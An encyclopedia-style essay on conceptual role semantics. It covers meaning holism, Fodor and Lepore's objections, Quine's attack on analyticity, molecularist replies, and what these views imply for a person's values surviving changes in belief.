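# Conceptual role semantics, meaning holism and the stability of values when theories change

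## What is conceptual role semantics?

Conceptual role semantics is the view, in the philosophy of language and mind, that a concept gets its meaning, or content, from the part it plays in a thinker's reasoning. A person uses the concept of a whale to draw inferences (it is a whale, so it is an animal), weigh evidence (that spout probably comes from a whale) and make decisions (keep the boat away from it). Philosophers call this whole pattern the concept's conceptual role. Because a concept's role changes when the thinker's beliefs change, the view raises the question of whether its meaning changes too, and whether a value can survive a change in the concepts used to state it.

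Conceptual role semantics is an answer to the question of what gives a person's words and thoughts any meaning at all. The philosopher Ned Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, distinguishes this question from a less basic one that linguists also study under the name "semantics". A linguist may ask, for example, how the meaning of "John hopes angels exist" depends on the meaning of "angels exist". The philosopher's question arises because the shapes of the letters don't explain why "cat" means something and "glurg" doesn't. It also arises for thoughts if people think in a language of thought. On that hypothesis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* sets out, a mental word for whales and a mental word for mammals combine into a mental sentence meaning that whales are mammals. Something must still give those mental words their meaning.

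### Relations to the world and relations among concepts

Some theories hold that a mental word gets its meaning from its relation to things in the world. On the crudest causal theory, a mental word CAT refers to cats if cats are what typically cause it to occur in the thinker's mind. Teleological theories appeal to evolutionary function, so CAT refers to cats if cats cause it when the mind is working as natural selection shaped it to work. Jerry Fodor, who argued against every form of conceptual role semantics, held a causal theory. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)* describes concepts, on his view, as unstructured "atoms" that get their content from relations to things in the environment.

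The other family of theories explains a concept's meaning by what a thinker does with it. The usual example is the word "and", because it is hard to point to anything in the world that causes it. A thinker who accepts P and accepts Q goes on to accept "P and Q", and one who accepts "P and Q" goes on to accept each half. Any mental symbol with that role means *and*, whatever it looks like.

Responding causally to something is not enough for having a concept of it. A thermostat responds reliably to temperature but understands nothing. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics*, a person who has the concept *red* must respond differently to red things and also know that a red thing is coloured and that it is not blue, which are inferential connections.

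Conceptual role semantics also has trouble explaining how thoughts can be about the world. Inference connects thoughts to other thoughts, but a belief about whales has to be about whales. David Chalmers (2021), in *Inferentialism, Australian-Style*, points out that one can often swap the contents of many mental symbols without changing any of their inferential roles, so it is hard to see how roles alone could determine what the symbols are about. He thinks causal and teleological theories do well for perception but look hopeless for concepts such as democracy or education. He proposes a two-tier account in which some other theory explains the content of a small stock of simple concepts, and inference builds the rest from them.

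### The Morning Star and the Evening Star

Venus shines before sunrise in some months and after sunset in others, and early sky-watchers took it for two bodies, the Morning Star and the Evening Star. The German logician Gottlob Frege made the example famous in 1892. A word's reference is the thing or things in the world that it picks out, and these two names have the same reference, Venus. If meaning were only reference, "the Morning Star is the Evening Star" would be as uninformative as "the Morning Star is the Morning Star". But the first was an astronomical discovery, while the second is trivial. A rational person can believe that the Morning Star is a planet and doubt that the Evening Star is one, or accept that table salt dissolves while wondering whether sodium chloride does.

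Two expressions can have the same reference but different conceptual roles. For someone who doesn't know that the Morning Star is the Evening Star, "the Morning Star is out" supports the conclusion that dawn is near, while "the Evening Star is out" supports the conclusion that night is near. *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology* (Block 1986) gives an example in which the difference affects behaviour. If Ned Block is standing in the road, the thought "I am in danger of being run over" makes him jump. The thought "Ned Block is in danger of being run over" is about the same man, but it may not make him move if he has forgotten who he is or thinks he is someone else.

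This proves that a theory of thinking needs something finer-grained than reference, but not that this finer-grained thing is meaning. A defender of reference can say that the sky-watcher has two mental words with the same content. Fodor accused Block of assuming that whatever remains of meaning after subtracting its relation to the world must still be meaning. Block thinks the dispute is largely verbal. He needs to claim only that what remains is an aspect of meaning or helps to determine it.

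Another motive for the view comes from science and bears more directly on theory change. Students of Newtonian mechanics learn "force", "mass" and "momentum" together, by solving problems with them, because the terms cannot be defined in words the students already know. Block adds that conceptual role semantics explains the historian of science Thomas Kuhn's observation that modern chemists cannot understand phlogiston theory, on which burning bodies give off a substance called phlogiston, until they learn some of its vocabulary. The word "principle", for example, had a role in that theory that no term in present-day science has.

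### Sellars, Harman, Block and Brandom

The slogan that meaning is use comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein. Most histories credit the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, writing in the 1950s, with turning it into a theory about inference, though Chalmers says Rudolf Carnap did so first, in 1934. Sellars thought of language as something like a game with permitted moves. Most moves go from one sentence to another, but he also recognised "language-entry" moves, such as from seeing a red apple to saying that it is red, and "language-departure" moves, such as from saying that one will leave to leaving.

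Gilbert Harman based the theory on thought rather than public speech. In his paper "(Nonsolipsistic) Conceptual Role Semantics", reproduced in part in the University of Hong Kong's *Excerpts of articles on conceptual role semantics*, he treats calculation as the basic use of symbols. Someone adding a column of figures is using symbols to think, not to communicate, and most thinking is like this. Words get their meanings from the thoughts they express, thoughts get theirs from the concepts in them, and concepts get theirs from their function in a person's psychology. Harman argues that the functions must belong to concepts rather than whole thoughts because most possible thoughts never occur to anyone. The belief that one has bathed in Coca-Cola, for example, has a clear content but no regular function. Even a concept as close to the senses as *green* depends partly on inference, such as inferring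 that certain fruits are unripe because they are green, or that something green in one place is not also red there.

Block wanted a theory of meaning that a science of the mind could use, and he defines conceptual role in causal terms. A thought's conceptual role is the part of its total causal role that bears on inference, decision and the like. It excludes causes and effects that are irrelevant to what the thought means, such as the good a happy thought may do for the immune system. *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology* compares this to considering only the part herring play in human dining and setting aside their other effects, such as those on what they eat and what eats them. Suppose a thinker has the mental sentence "if Felix is a cat, Felix is an animal". The "if" in it means *if* because of what the sentence tends to do. Together with "Felix is a cat", it tends to produce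 "Felix is an animal", and together with "Felix is not an animal", it tends to produce "Felix is not a cat".

Causal tendencies include tendencies to make mistakes, which is a persistent problem for theories like Block's. A man who regularly mistakes coyotes for dogs is disposed to call coyotes "dogs". If his dispositions settle what he means, it is not obvious why he is making a mistake rather than correctly using a word that covers both animals. Saul Kripke made the same point with arithmetic. Someone who answers "5" to "57 + 65" may be adding badly, or may be correctly computing a strange function that agrees with addition everywhere else.

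Robert Brandom avoids the difficulty by starting from what people ought to infer. On his account, a speaker who asserts something takes on a commitment that others may hold her to, and a word's meaning lies in the inferences that a community treats as proper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) uses gold as an example. A person may change her mind about gold's atomic number, but the inferences she should make about it stay the same. This approach raises new questions about which group sets the standard, and whether it does so through its experts or its majority. Block can't simply adopt Brandom's solution, because he wants a psychology of individuals.

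These are outlines, and Block himself calls conceptual role semantics more of a framework for a theory than a theory. Philosophers even disagree about whether a meaning *is* a role. In *Conceptual Role Semantics*, Mark Greenberg and Gilbert Harman commit the view only to the claim that roles determine or explain meanings. The difference matters because it affects whether a new role must bring a new meaning. It must if the role is the meaning, but if the role only determines the meaning, two different roles might determine the same one, as 2 + 3 and 1 + 4 determine the same number.

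### Where a role stops

Block's conceptual roles stop at the skin. They run from the stimulation of the senses, through reasoning, to the movement of the body, and they leave out the objects that the person sees and handles. Philosophers call such roles "short-arm". Harman's are "long-arm": they include perceiving and acting on things in the world. (Some writers draw the line further in, and keep "short-arm" for roles made up of inferences alone.)

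Hilary Putnam's story of Twin Earth shows why it matters whether a concept's role stops at the skin or extends into the world. Twin Earth is exactly like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its lakes is a different chemical, XYZ. Block imagines that he and his double are each standing beside a swimming pool with their trousers on fire, thinking that water puts out fires. Both jump in for the same reason. If the role stops at the skin, the two men's concepts have the same role, which suits a psychologist who wants to explain why they jump. If it extends to the pool, the roles differ, because one man is dealing with water and the other with XYZ.

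Each choice has a drawback. Block needs a separate account of reference, so he adopts a "two-factor" theory, in which role and reference are the two components of meaning. Harman needs only one factor, but then the role of a person's concept depends partly on chemistry she may know nothing about. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the worry that she would no longer know what she is thinking.

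### A network of four concepts

In *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics*, the computer scientist William Rapaport models a mind as a network in which concepts are nodes and links join them into beliefs. A node with no links would give a thinker no information, and a node means more as it acquires more links. A small network of this kind is enough to show where philosophers disagree. An imaginary sailor, for example, has the concepts *whale*, *fish*, *mammal* and *breathes air*. He grows up believing that whales are fish, though he has watched them come up to breathe, and then he reads some zoology.

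| Inference | Before reading | After reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| from *whale* to *fish* | yes | no |
| from *whale* to *mammal* | no | yes |
| from *whale* to *breathes air* | yes | yes |
| from *mammal* to *breathes air* | yes | yes |
| from *fish* to *does not breathe air* | no | yes |

The book told him only about whales, but the last row changed too. When he classed whales as fish, he knew of fish that breathe air. After he stopped, he knew of none (he has never heard of lungfish), so he began to draw a new conclusion about fish.

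Atomism is the view that each concept has its meaning independently of every other. Block (1998) reports in *Holism* that Fodor even allowed for a mind with exactly one belief, so a creature could have the concept *cat* and no other. Suppose a sailor who thought whales were fish learns from a book that they are not. For an atomist, his word "whale" keeps its meaning because it picked out whales before he read the book and still does. Molecularism ties a concept's meaning to a limited set of its connections. "Bachelor", for instance, might depend only on "man" and "never married", and not on anything else people believe about bachelors. For a molecularist, the sailor's word has changed its meaning if that set included the connection from *whale* to *fish*, but not if it included only the connection to *breathes air*.

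Meaning holism is the view that the meanings of all the concepts in a system depend on one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a chain that links "squirrel" to "animal", "animal" to "koala" and "koala" to "Australia". Such chains connect every word with every other. According to holism, the meanings of all four of the sailor's concepts have changed, including *mammal* and *breathes air*, about which he might say he had learned nothing. Someone who accepts conceptual role semantics can be a molecularist or a holist, though hardly an atomist. Fodor and Ernest Lepore based their main objection on the claim that such a person must end up a holist.

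The sailor may not care much what happens to the meaning of "whale". But philosophers also give conceptual role accounts of moral words, as Chrisman explains in *Conceptual Role Accounts of Meaning in Metaethics*, and the concepts people use to state what they care about have roles like any others.

Suppose a woman resolves at twenty to look after her health, which she associates with being thin and avoiding fat. By fifty, after reading more and nursing two parents, she associates health with strength and sleep, and she no longer avoids fat. If a concept gets its meaning from its role in a person's thinking, then "health" no longer means quite what it meant when she made the resolution. Has she kept her value and learned more about what serves it, or has she replaced it with a different value that has the same name?

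## Does changing one belief change the meaning of every concept?

According to one argument, the woman who resolved at twenty to look after her health had lost her original concept of health long before she turned fifty. Reading a single article about cholesterol would have been enough. The first three steps of the argument lead from conceptual role semantics to meaning holism. Fodor and Lepore's *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role* sets out these steps in order to criticise them. Two more steps bring in changes of belief.

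1. The inferences in which a concept takes part fix its meaning, at least partly.
2. No principled line separates the inferences that fix its meaning from the ones that don't.
3. So all the inferences in which a concept takes part fix its meaning.
4. A change of belief changes some of those inferences.
5. So a change of belief changes the meanings of the concepts involved.

The first premise is conceptual role semantics, and the fourth is hard to deny. Fodor and Lepore begin by counting any tendency of one belief to cause another as an inference. By that standard, even a trivial new belief adds new inferences.

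Strictly, the conclusion applies only to the concepts in the belief that changed. But if a concept's connections depend partly on the meanings of the concepts they lead to, the change spreads further, along chains like the one from "squirrel" to "Australia". When the meaning of the sailor's *whale* changes, so does one of the connections of his *mammal*, and therefore the meaning of *mammal* changes too.

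### Quine and the missing line

Most of the dispute is about the second premise. Philosophers used to draw the line by dividing truths into analytic ones, which are true because of meaning alone, and synthetic ones, which are true partly because of how the world is. Their standard example of an analytic truth was "bachelors are unmarried", while "bachelors are untidy" would be synthetic. A conceptual role theorist who accepted this division could say that only analytic inferences fix meaning. A person could then learn any number of facts about bachelors without changing their concept of a bachelor.

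W. V. Quine attacked the division between analytic and synthetic truths in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951). One of his complaints was that explanations of it are circular. Philosophers say that an analytic truth holds because certain expressions mean the same. To explain sameness of meaning, they appeal to definition or necessity, which they can't explain without relying on analyticity again.

Brandom (2007), in *Inferentialism and Some of Its Challenges*, puts Quine's challenge in terms of how people use words, which a theory of meaning is supposed to explain. If some inferences are good because of meaning and others because of the facts, people ought to treat the two kinds differently. Quine looked for the difference and couldn't find one. People sometimes give up claims they considered analytic, or true by definition, so the difference can't be that they keep such claims whatever they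 learn. The sailor might once have said that whales are fish by definition, and he gave that up after reading a book.

Sellars thought that only some inferences determine a concept's meaning. He tied the meaning of "copper" to inferences backed by laws of nature, such as the inference that a copper coin will melt at about 1,083 °C. Brandom grants that, on this view, every newly discovered law changes a concept, so Sellars's distinction doesn't keep meanings stable when a theory changes.

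Even if Quine was right that nobody can draw a line between the inferences that fix meaning and those that don't, it doesn't follow that every inference fixes meaning. Similarly, nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, but it doesn't follow that every man is bald. Fodor and Lepore admit that the step is a slippery slope argument, a kind notorious for leading from true premises to false conclusions, but they set this fault aside because they have a different objection.

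Block (1993), in *Holism, Hyper-analyticity and Hyper-compositionality*, gives a slightly better reason for saying that all of a concept's inferences fix its meaning. If no inferences fixed meaning, a great many words would have the same empty meaning, and the theorist has no justification for stopping anywhere between none and all. "All" is therefore the least arbitrary answer for a theorist, but it may still be false, because a concept might have a core of meaning-fixing inferences without a sharp boundary, as molecularists hold.

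It is also unclear what Quine is supposed to have proved. Boghossian (1993), in *Does an Inferential Role Semantics Rest Upon a Mistake?*, finds Fodor and Lepore crediting him with three different claims at different times. The first is that nothing is true by virtue of meaning alone. Anyone who thinks that words have definite meanings should reject this, since two words might mean the same. Fodor and Lepore imagine a speaker trained to say "dog" and "shmog" in response to the same things, for whom "whatever is a dog is a shmog" would be true by meaning alone. The second is that no such truths are knowable without experience, which conceptual role semantics never had to deny. The third is that there are no inferences a person must accept in order to mean what she does. This contradicts the first premise of the argument for holism, so it can't support that argument. The argument needs the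 more modest claim that nobody can say which inferences those are, and holism doesn't follow from that claim.

### Two boys and a word for a drink

In *An Argument for Holism*, Block (1995) reaches a similar conclusion without relying on Quine. His argument concerns narrow content, which is fixed by what is inside the thinker, while wide content also depends on what the thinker's concepts refer to. He isn't sure that narrow content exists, but he argues that if it does, any substantial change in what a person believes about something changes the narrow content of her word for it.

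Bruce and Walter live in an imaginary country where the word "grug" means beer in Bruce's part and whiskey in Walter's. At age ten they are identical, molecule for molecule, and all they know about grug is that it is a brownish liquid that grown-ups drink at parties and that makes them act funny. Since everything inside them is the same, their words have the same narrow content.

By twelve, Bruce has learned that the drink his neighbours call "grug" is cheap and comes in small cans, while Walter has learned that the drink his neighbours call "grug" is expensive and comes in litre bottles. Each has also learned how people use the word in the other part of the country, so each now has two words, a home "grug" and a foreign "grug". For Bruce, these differ in narrow content as much as "beer" and "whiskey" do for an English speaker. If they didn't, narrow content would be no use for explaining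 what he does. Bruce's foreign "grug" has the same narrow content as Walter's home "grug", because the boys believe the same things about that drink, apart from whose word it is. So Bruce's home "grug" must differ in narrow content from Walter's home "grug". The two were the same when the boys were ten, so at least one has changed, and since the boys' histories are exactly parallel, both have.

Nothing unusual happened to the boys between the ages of ten and twelve. Block says that reading the *New York Times* can produce this sort of change in one sitting. He also rules out Fodor's suggestion that a concept changes only when a person learns what the thing really is, because the boys never learn how people brew beer or distil whiskey.

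A weak point in this argument is its assumption that "same content" stands for the same relation whether we compare the two boys, two words in one boy's head, or one boy's word at ten and at twelve. Hartry Field, who had worked out a similar argument in an unpublished paper, rejected that assumption. Block himself once had two mental files labelled "panda", with the same information in each, for what he took to be two animals. He notices that two files are enough for two contents within one head, but that beliefs seem to matter much more when we compare two people. He concedes that if there is more than one kind of narrow content, holism may be true but no longer troubling.

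### Nobody disagrees and nobody changes her mind

Block describes a case in which one person infers from "this is a rattling snake" to "this is dangerous", and another doesn't. If every inference contributes to meaning, the two mean different things by "rattling", "snake" and "dangerous". When one accepts the sentence "Rattling snakes are dangerous" and the other rejects it, they only seem to disagree, because the sentence means something different for each of them. The same applies to one person who accepts the sentence on Monday and rejects it on Tuesday. On this view, she hasn't changed her mind, because what she rejects isn't what she accepted. Nor do two people who both say "lead is heavy" strictly agree, because they are bound to have some different beliefs about lead and so mean different things by the word.

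Fodor and Lepore add that nobody could translate anything, or contradict or refute anyone. Scientific progress would also be hard to describe. Ernest Rutherford said that electrons orbit the nucleus, and a physicist today would like to say he was wrong. But Brandom points out that if Rutherford meant something else by "electron", the physicist can't state his claim. She also can't fall back on beliefs they share, such as that electrons have a negative charge, because "charge" would also have meant something different to him.

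Boghossian also mentions a problem for psychological laws. A psychologist may want to say that thirsty people who believe there is water in the next room tend to go there. This law covers many people only if they can share that belief. If everyone's concept of water is slightly different, the law applies to only one person, and it stops applying to her when she learns something new about water.

These consequences are hard to believe, and most philosophers take them as a reason to reject whatever leads to them. Fodor and Lepore more cautiously grant that a convinced holist could accept them all. Block thinks his two-factor theory lets him avoid choosing between accepting the consequences and rejecting the view that leads to them. A man who says that toads cause warts and later denies it may have changed the narrow content of "toad", but he was talking about toads and warts both times, so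 he has still contradicted himself. Block compares this to sorting bathtubs, which an architect does by shape and an accountant by price. Similarly, people discussing disagreement sort beliefs by what would make them true, while psychologists explaining behaviour may need to sort them more finely. Block's reply depends on reference staying the same when beliefs change.

### The dangerous brown cow

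Fodor and Lepore have another argument, which doesn't depend on how strange the consequences are. It uses the principle of compositionality, which says that the meanings of a phrase's parts and the way they are combined determine the meaning of the whole. They call this principle non-negotiable because it explains three features of language. First, speakers can understand endlessly many sentences they have never encountered. Second, a language that can express that John loves Mary can also express that Mary loves John. Third, the parts of a sentence stand for parts of what it expresses, so in "John loves Mary" one word refers to John and another to Mary.

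Conceptual roles don't seem to be compositional. Suppose someone believes that brown cows are dangerous. She infers "dangerous" from "brown cow", and that inference is part of the role of "brown cow" for her. She also infers "brown animal" and "not a green cow". These two inferences come from the parts, since "cow" leads to "animal" and "brown" leads to "not green". But neither "brown" nor "cow" leads to "dangerous". That inference comes from her belief about brown cows in particular. Since meanings are compositional and roles are not, meanings can't be roles.

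Defining roles by probabilities doesn't obviously help. Field had proposed measuring a thought's role by how probable the thinker would find it if she supposed that one or another of her other thoughts was true. A woman might believe that there are 1,000 cows and 10,000 brown things, that ten of the cows are brown, that nine of those ten are dangerous, and that everything else is harmless. For her, a cow has a 0.9 per cent chance of being dangerous and a brown thing has a 0.09 per cent chance, but a brown cow has a 90 per cent chance. Her neighbour agrees about how many cows and brown things there are, but believes that the only dangerous things are nine white cows and nine brown dogs. His figures for cows and brown things match hers, but his figure for brown cows is zero, so no rule could derive the figure for brown cows from the other two.

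A conceptual role theorist might retreat to saying that a concept's meaning is only its role in analytic inferences. The inference from "brown cow" to "brown animal" would then count, but the one to "dangerous" would not, as compositionality requires. However, the theorist would need the analytic-synthetic distinction, which Quine attacked. She would also need a way to identify analytic inferences without already mentioning meaning, or the theory would be circular. Fodor and Lepore think that compositionality by itself guarantees some analytic inferences, such as the one from "brown cow" to "brown", which depends only on the structure of the phrase. It doesn't guarantee the inference from "brown cow" to "animal", which depends on the meaning of "cow".

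Fodor and Lepore conclude that nobody can accept conceptual role semantics and compositionality while also rejecting the analytic-synthetic distinction. They won't give up compositionality, so a conceptual role theorist can keep her theory only by accepting the distinction, which Quine rejected. Otherwise, meaning must come from relations between words and things in the world, as in Fodor's own theory. They doubt that a graded distinction would help, because if a language were only more or less compositional, people would be only more or less able to understand new sentences.

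The compositionality argument also undermines the argument for holism. If there is a principled distinction between analytic and synthetic inferences, the second premise of the argument for holism is false. If there isn't, compositionality rules out conceptual role semantics, so the first premise is false. So if Fodor and Lepore are right about compositionality, the alarming consequences do not follow from a true theory of meaning.

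### Putting the danger into "cow"

Block replies to the brown cow example by including in the role of "cow" the inference from being a cow to being *dangerous if brown*. The roles of the parts then fix the role of "brown cow". He thinks this is natural because people draw inferences between sentences, not between words, so theorists construct a word's role from the roles of the sentences containing it. On his proposal, a sentence's role is a pair made up of the set of inferences that lead to it and the set that lead from it. A word's role is the collection of these pairs for all the sentences in which it occurs, so whatever goes into the role of "brown cows are dangerous" also goes into the role of "cow".

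The same reply applies to the probabilities. The role of "this cow is dangerous" includes the sentence's probability on every supposition, not just the single figure of 0.9 per cent. On the supposition that the cow is brown, the woman gives the sentence a probability of 90 per cent and her neighbour gives it zero, so their words already differ in role before anyone combines them.

This satisfies the definition of compositionality, but in a rather trivial way. The role of "water" fixes the role of "water floats ships" because the role of that whole sentence is already in the collection. This can't explain how someone understands the sentence on first hearing it, and the need to explain that was one of Fodor and Lepore's reasons for insisting on compositionality. Block agrees, but says that the explanation should come from a psychological theory of how people store and combine meanings, and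 that other theories of meaning don't provide it either. His reply is a fair defense of semantics, but it fits a little awkwardly with his recommending conceptual roles for their use in psychology.

In their 1992 book *Holism*, Fodor and Lepore object that on this view "rattling snakes are dangerous" would be analytic for anyone who believed it, which they call "perfectly mad". Block asks why that is mad. Fodor and Lepore can't reply that nothing is analytic, since they accept the inference from "brown cow" to "brown". If they reply that people would be unable to disagree about snakes, they are repeating the instability argument, and their appeal to compositionality has added nothing.

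McCullagh, in *Do inferential roles compose?*, gets the same result with a finite set of rules. One rule might allow a speaker to replace "brown" with "dangerous" only where the thing described is also a cow, as in "Bertha is brown and is a cow". Even the most ordinary inferences have restrictions, so restricting a rule in this way is less contrived than it may look. A speaker can go from "John's suit is brown" to "John's suit is coloured", but not from "nothing in Gerald's room is brown" to "nothing in Gerald's room is coloured". Finitely many such rules would be enough, since a brain stores only finitely many beliefs and works out the rest from them.

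When a farmer learns to fear brown cows, a theorist could attach the new inference rule to "cow" just as well as to "brown". McCullagh sees no harm in this, because the farmer draws the same inferences either way. But it is a problem for anyone who wants to say which word changed its meaning.

### What Boghossian and Brandom say instead

Boghossian thinks holism is wrong for other reasons, but he leaves its defence against the brown cow argument to Block. His own reply concerns the fallback view that only some inferences fix a word's meaning. Fodor and Lepore assume that any inference that helps to fix a word's meaning must be analytic, and therefore valid. Boghossian says this confuses treating an inference as valid with its being valid. Perhaps nobody could mean what the sailor's shipmates meant by "whale" without being ready to infer that a whale is a fish. That inference would then help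 to fix the word's meaning even though it is invalid.

So a theorist can say that some inferences determine meaning without saying that any of them are true by meaning alone, and Quine's attack on truth by meaning doesn't apply to that claim. Block reaches a similar view, but only for narrow content. If the Feynman on Twin Earth was only a front man for a shy genius, someone there could still have a thought with the same narrow content as our thought "Feynman was a genius." Our thought would be true and theirs false, so the narrow content they share is neither true nor false, and therefore can't be true by meaning. Boghossian's version is simpler and also covers wide content. He still needs an account of which inferences determine meaning, and he says nobody has come close to giving one.

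Brandom is willing to count all the inferences and to give up compositionality. In *Between Saying and Doing*, he explains the meaning of a sentence by what is incompatible with it. "The ball is not red" is incompatible with anything that entails that the ball is red, such as "the ball is scarlet". "Scarlet" entails "red" because everything incompatible with being red is also incompatible with being scarlet. So to work out what "not red" means, one has to know what "scarlet" rules out, even though "scarlet" is not part of the phrase.

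This makes the theory non-compositional, but Brandom says it is still recursive. Given the meanings of all the simpler sentences, its rules yield the meanings of the more complicated ones built from them with "not" and "and", and the rules can be applied again without end. If that is right, a language can allow endlessly many new sentences without being compositional, and Fodor and Lepore were wrong to treat compositionality as non-negotiable.

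Fermüller and Hafner (2022), in *Revisiting Brandom's Incompatibility Semantics*, object that the claim relies on an assumption that doesn't fit the uses Brandom has in mind for the theory. The rules for "not" and "and" also apply to whole sentences, so they don't yet explain how "brown" and "cow" make "brown cow". In their 2007 reply to Brandom, Fodor and Lepore insist that the meanings of sentences depend on the meanings of words. They allow that an interpreter of a foreign language probably has to start from whole sentences, and that a child learning to speak may too. But people need not discover meanings in the order in which those meanings depend on one another.

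### What happens to a value

Fodor and Lepore don't discuss values, but their instability argument applies to values too. When the woman resolves to look after her health, what she resolves to do depends partly on her concept *health*. If reading about cholesterol changes that concept, her resolution changes too, even if she hasn't reconsidered it and still expresses it in the same words.

In *Meaning holism and De Re Ascription*, Whiting distinguishes two problems that holism creates, one for communication and one for constancy of meaning. Values raise the second, and some answers to the first don't carry over to it. Brandom, for example, suggests that two people can understand each other without sharing a meaning, as long as each can work out what a remark commits the other to and what the same remark would commit them to if they made it. At fifty, the woman can do this with her younger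 self. She can remember that at twenty she would have counted a thin and sleepless person as healthy, and see what her resolution required of her then. She can understand the old resolution this way and still not know whether she has it now.

The compositionality argument matters for values only because it challenges conceptual role semantics. If it succeeds, meanings aren't roles, and the change in the role of "health" is no reason to think its meaning changed. But the replies to it are fairly strong, and if they work, the instability argument still needs an answer. Block's reply even makes the problem worse. He protects compositionality by including beliefs about brown cows in the meaning of "cow", so he would also have to include beliefs about the health of ninety-year-olds in the meaning of "health". The woman's concept would then change when she learned something about ninety-year-olds,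 even if it made no difference to how she thought she should live.

The instability argument also makes it hard to say that anyone has rejected a value. Suppose that at fifty the woman decides her resolution was a mistake and says, "I was wrong to care so much about my health." If the man who denies that toads cause warts isn't denying what he used to believe, then she isn't rejecting what she used to care about, even though she no longer has her old value.

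## Can meaning depend on only some of a concept's connections?

Between the ages of twenty and fifty, the woman who resolved to look after her health changed many of the inferences she draws with the concept of health. A molecularist can say she still has the same concept, provided the changes didn't affect its core, the limited set of connections that fix its meaning. If "health" has a core, she could read about cholesterol without losing her value, and she could also change her mind about it. But a molecularist needs a criterion for what belongs to a core. Philosophers have proposed several, which agree fairly well about "and" but much less well about words for natural kinds, such as "whale".

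### Ways of choosing a core

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Dummett argued that if the meaning of each word depended on the meanings of all the others, nobody could learn any part of a language without mastering the whole. Children do learn language in parts, so they must learn some words before others. A child may need "animal" before she can learn what a whale is, but she can learn "animal" without ever hearing of whales. On this criterion, a word's core consists of its connections to the words a learner needs first. "And" is an easy case, because a child who understands some simple sentences has only to learn when she may join two of them and what she may conclude from the result. "Whale" is harder, because one child learns it from a picture book of mammals and another from a father who calls it a big fish.

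A holist can reply that a three-year-old has mastered a small language of her own, not part of English, and that she keeps replacing it with larger ones. But then the holist has difficulty explaining how she and her mother understand each other in the meantime.

Christopher Peacocke, in *A Study of Concepts* (1992), asks what a thinker must do to have a concept, and calls the answer its possession condition. To have the concept *and*, she must find the usual steps to and from "P and Q" "primitively" compelling. Boghossian borrows the term in *Debating the A Priori* (2020), written with Timothy Williamson, and explains that the steps must compel her when she considers them on their own, without help from other beliefs.

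The sailor's step from "whale" to "breathes air" fails this test because it relies on what he saw from the deck. His step from "whale" to "fish" might pass, because he grew up with it and never inferred it from anything else. Peacocke could answer that a possession condition covers only what *anyone* with the concept must find compelling, and that zoologists have the concept *whale* without finding this step compelling. But that assumes the sailor and the zoologists share a concept, which the criterion was supposed to settle. Rives (2005), in *Concepts*, traces much of the disagreement between Peacocke and Fodor to their purposes. Peacocke wants a theory of concepts mainly to explain what makes judgements justified, and Fodor wants one to explain how minds work.

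Paul Horwich selects a word's core connections by what they explain, roughly as a physicist selects a basic law. People accept many sentences containing a given word, and some of these habits of acceptance explain the others. In *Meaning* (1998), Horwich identifies the word's meaning with the basic pattern of acceptance that, together with other facts about the speaker, explains the rest of her use of the word. For "and", the pattern is a tendency to accept "P and Q" when and only when she accepts both P and Q. For "whale", it might be a tendency to apply the word to whatever has the same underlying nature as the animals people point out as whales. The sailor had this tendency before and after he read some zoology. It also explains why he stopped calling whales fish, so his acceptance of "whales are fish" wasn't basic.

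In *Analyticity Reconsidered*, Boghossian (1996) defends a version of the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths. He concedes to Quine that even "copper is copper" is true partly because of the world, in which everything is identical with itself. For Boghossian, a sentence is analytic in the sense that matters if understanding it is enough to justify someone in believing it. He applies this to logic through implicit definition, the idea that people give a logical word its meaning by adopting rules for it. "And" means whatever makes the usual inferences valid. Given what "and" means, then, those inferences are valid, and a person who understands the word is entitled to draw them.

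Quine objected that nobody could adopt such rules without already having logical words. The rule for "and" covers infinitely many sentences, so a person would have to state it in general terms, using words like "every" and "and". Boghossian replies that following a rule doesn't require stating it. A child can be disposed to infer according to the rule long before she can state it.

Outside logic, Boghossian relies on synonyms. Replacing "vixen" with "female fox" turns "every vixen is a female fox" into the logical truth "every female fox is a female fox". He argues that anyone who thinks words have definite meanings must allow for synonyms. If there is a fact about what "cow" means, there must also be a fact about whether the French "vache" means the same, since there is nothing special about the letters c, o and w. This is convincing, but it doesn't help much with "whale", which has no such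 definition in simpler words.

In *Precis of Coming to Our Senses*, Michael Devitt (1997) holds that a property of a word is part of its meaning only if it helps people explain behaviour or serves as a guide to reality. For example, if a woman believes that the last bus has gone, her husband can predict that she will walk, and he can also conclude that the bus has gone. Devitt argues that the properties that serve these purposes are the ones that determine what the word refers to. Some of these are inferential, and "bachelor" may refer to bachelors through its connection to "unmarried". Others are causal. If "whale" refers to whales because of a causal history linking the word to the animals, the sailor's opinions about fish aren't part of its meaning. "And" doesn't refer to an object, but one can extend the criterion to whatever determines how the truth of "P and Q" depends on the truth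 of P and of Q. This probably picks out the same inferences.

### Does the core keep growing?

Devitt argues that Fodor and Lepore run together two demands when they charge that molecularists have no principled way to choose which inferences count toward meaning. The first is to explain why these inferences and not others make up the meaning of "bachelor". Devitt sees no need to meet this demand, because being a capitalist or an echidna also consists in some properties and not others, and there may be no further explanation. The second is to explain why anything made up of so few inferences should count as a meaning. Devitt answers that people want to attribute the same belief to many different thinkers. They say that both physicists and people who know no physics believe atoms are small, although the two groups draw very different inferences about atoms. If every inference counted, hardly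 any two people would share the belief. Similarly, if economists defined money by its connections to everything else in the world economy at a given moment, they would need a new definition at the next, and economics would be useless.

This is a good reason to think that the meanings people ordinarily attribute to one another depend on only some of a concept's inferences, but it is less helpful for working out which ones.

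The charge is weakest against "and", where the critics concede a lot. Boghossian points out that Fodor thinks logical words get their meanings from their roles. Fodor also insists that words have definite meanings, and denies that any special inferences fix them. Boghossian argues that these three views are inconsistent. If "and" gets its meaning from certain inferences, but there is no fact about which ones, then there is no fact about what "and" means.

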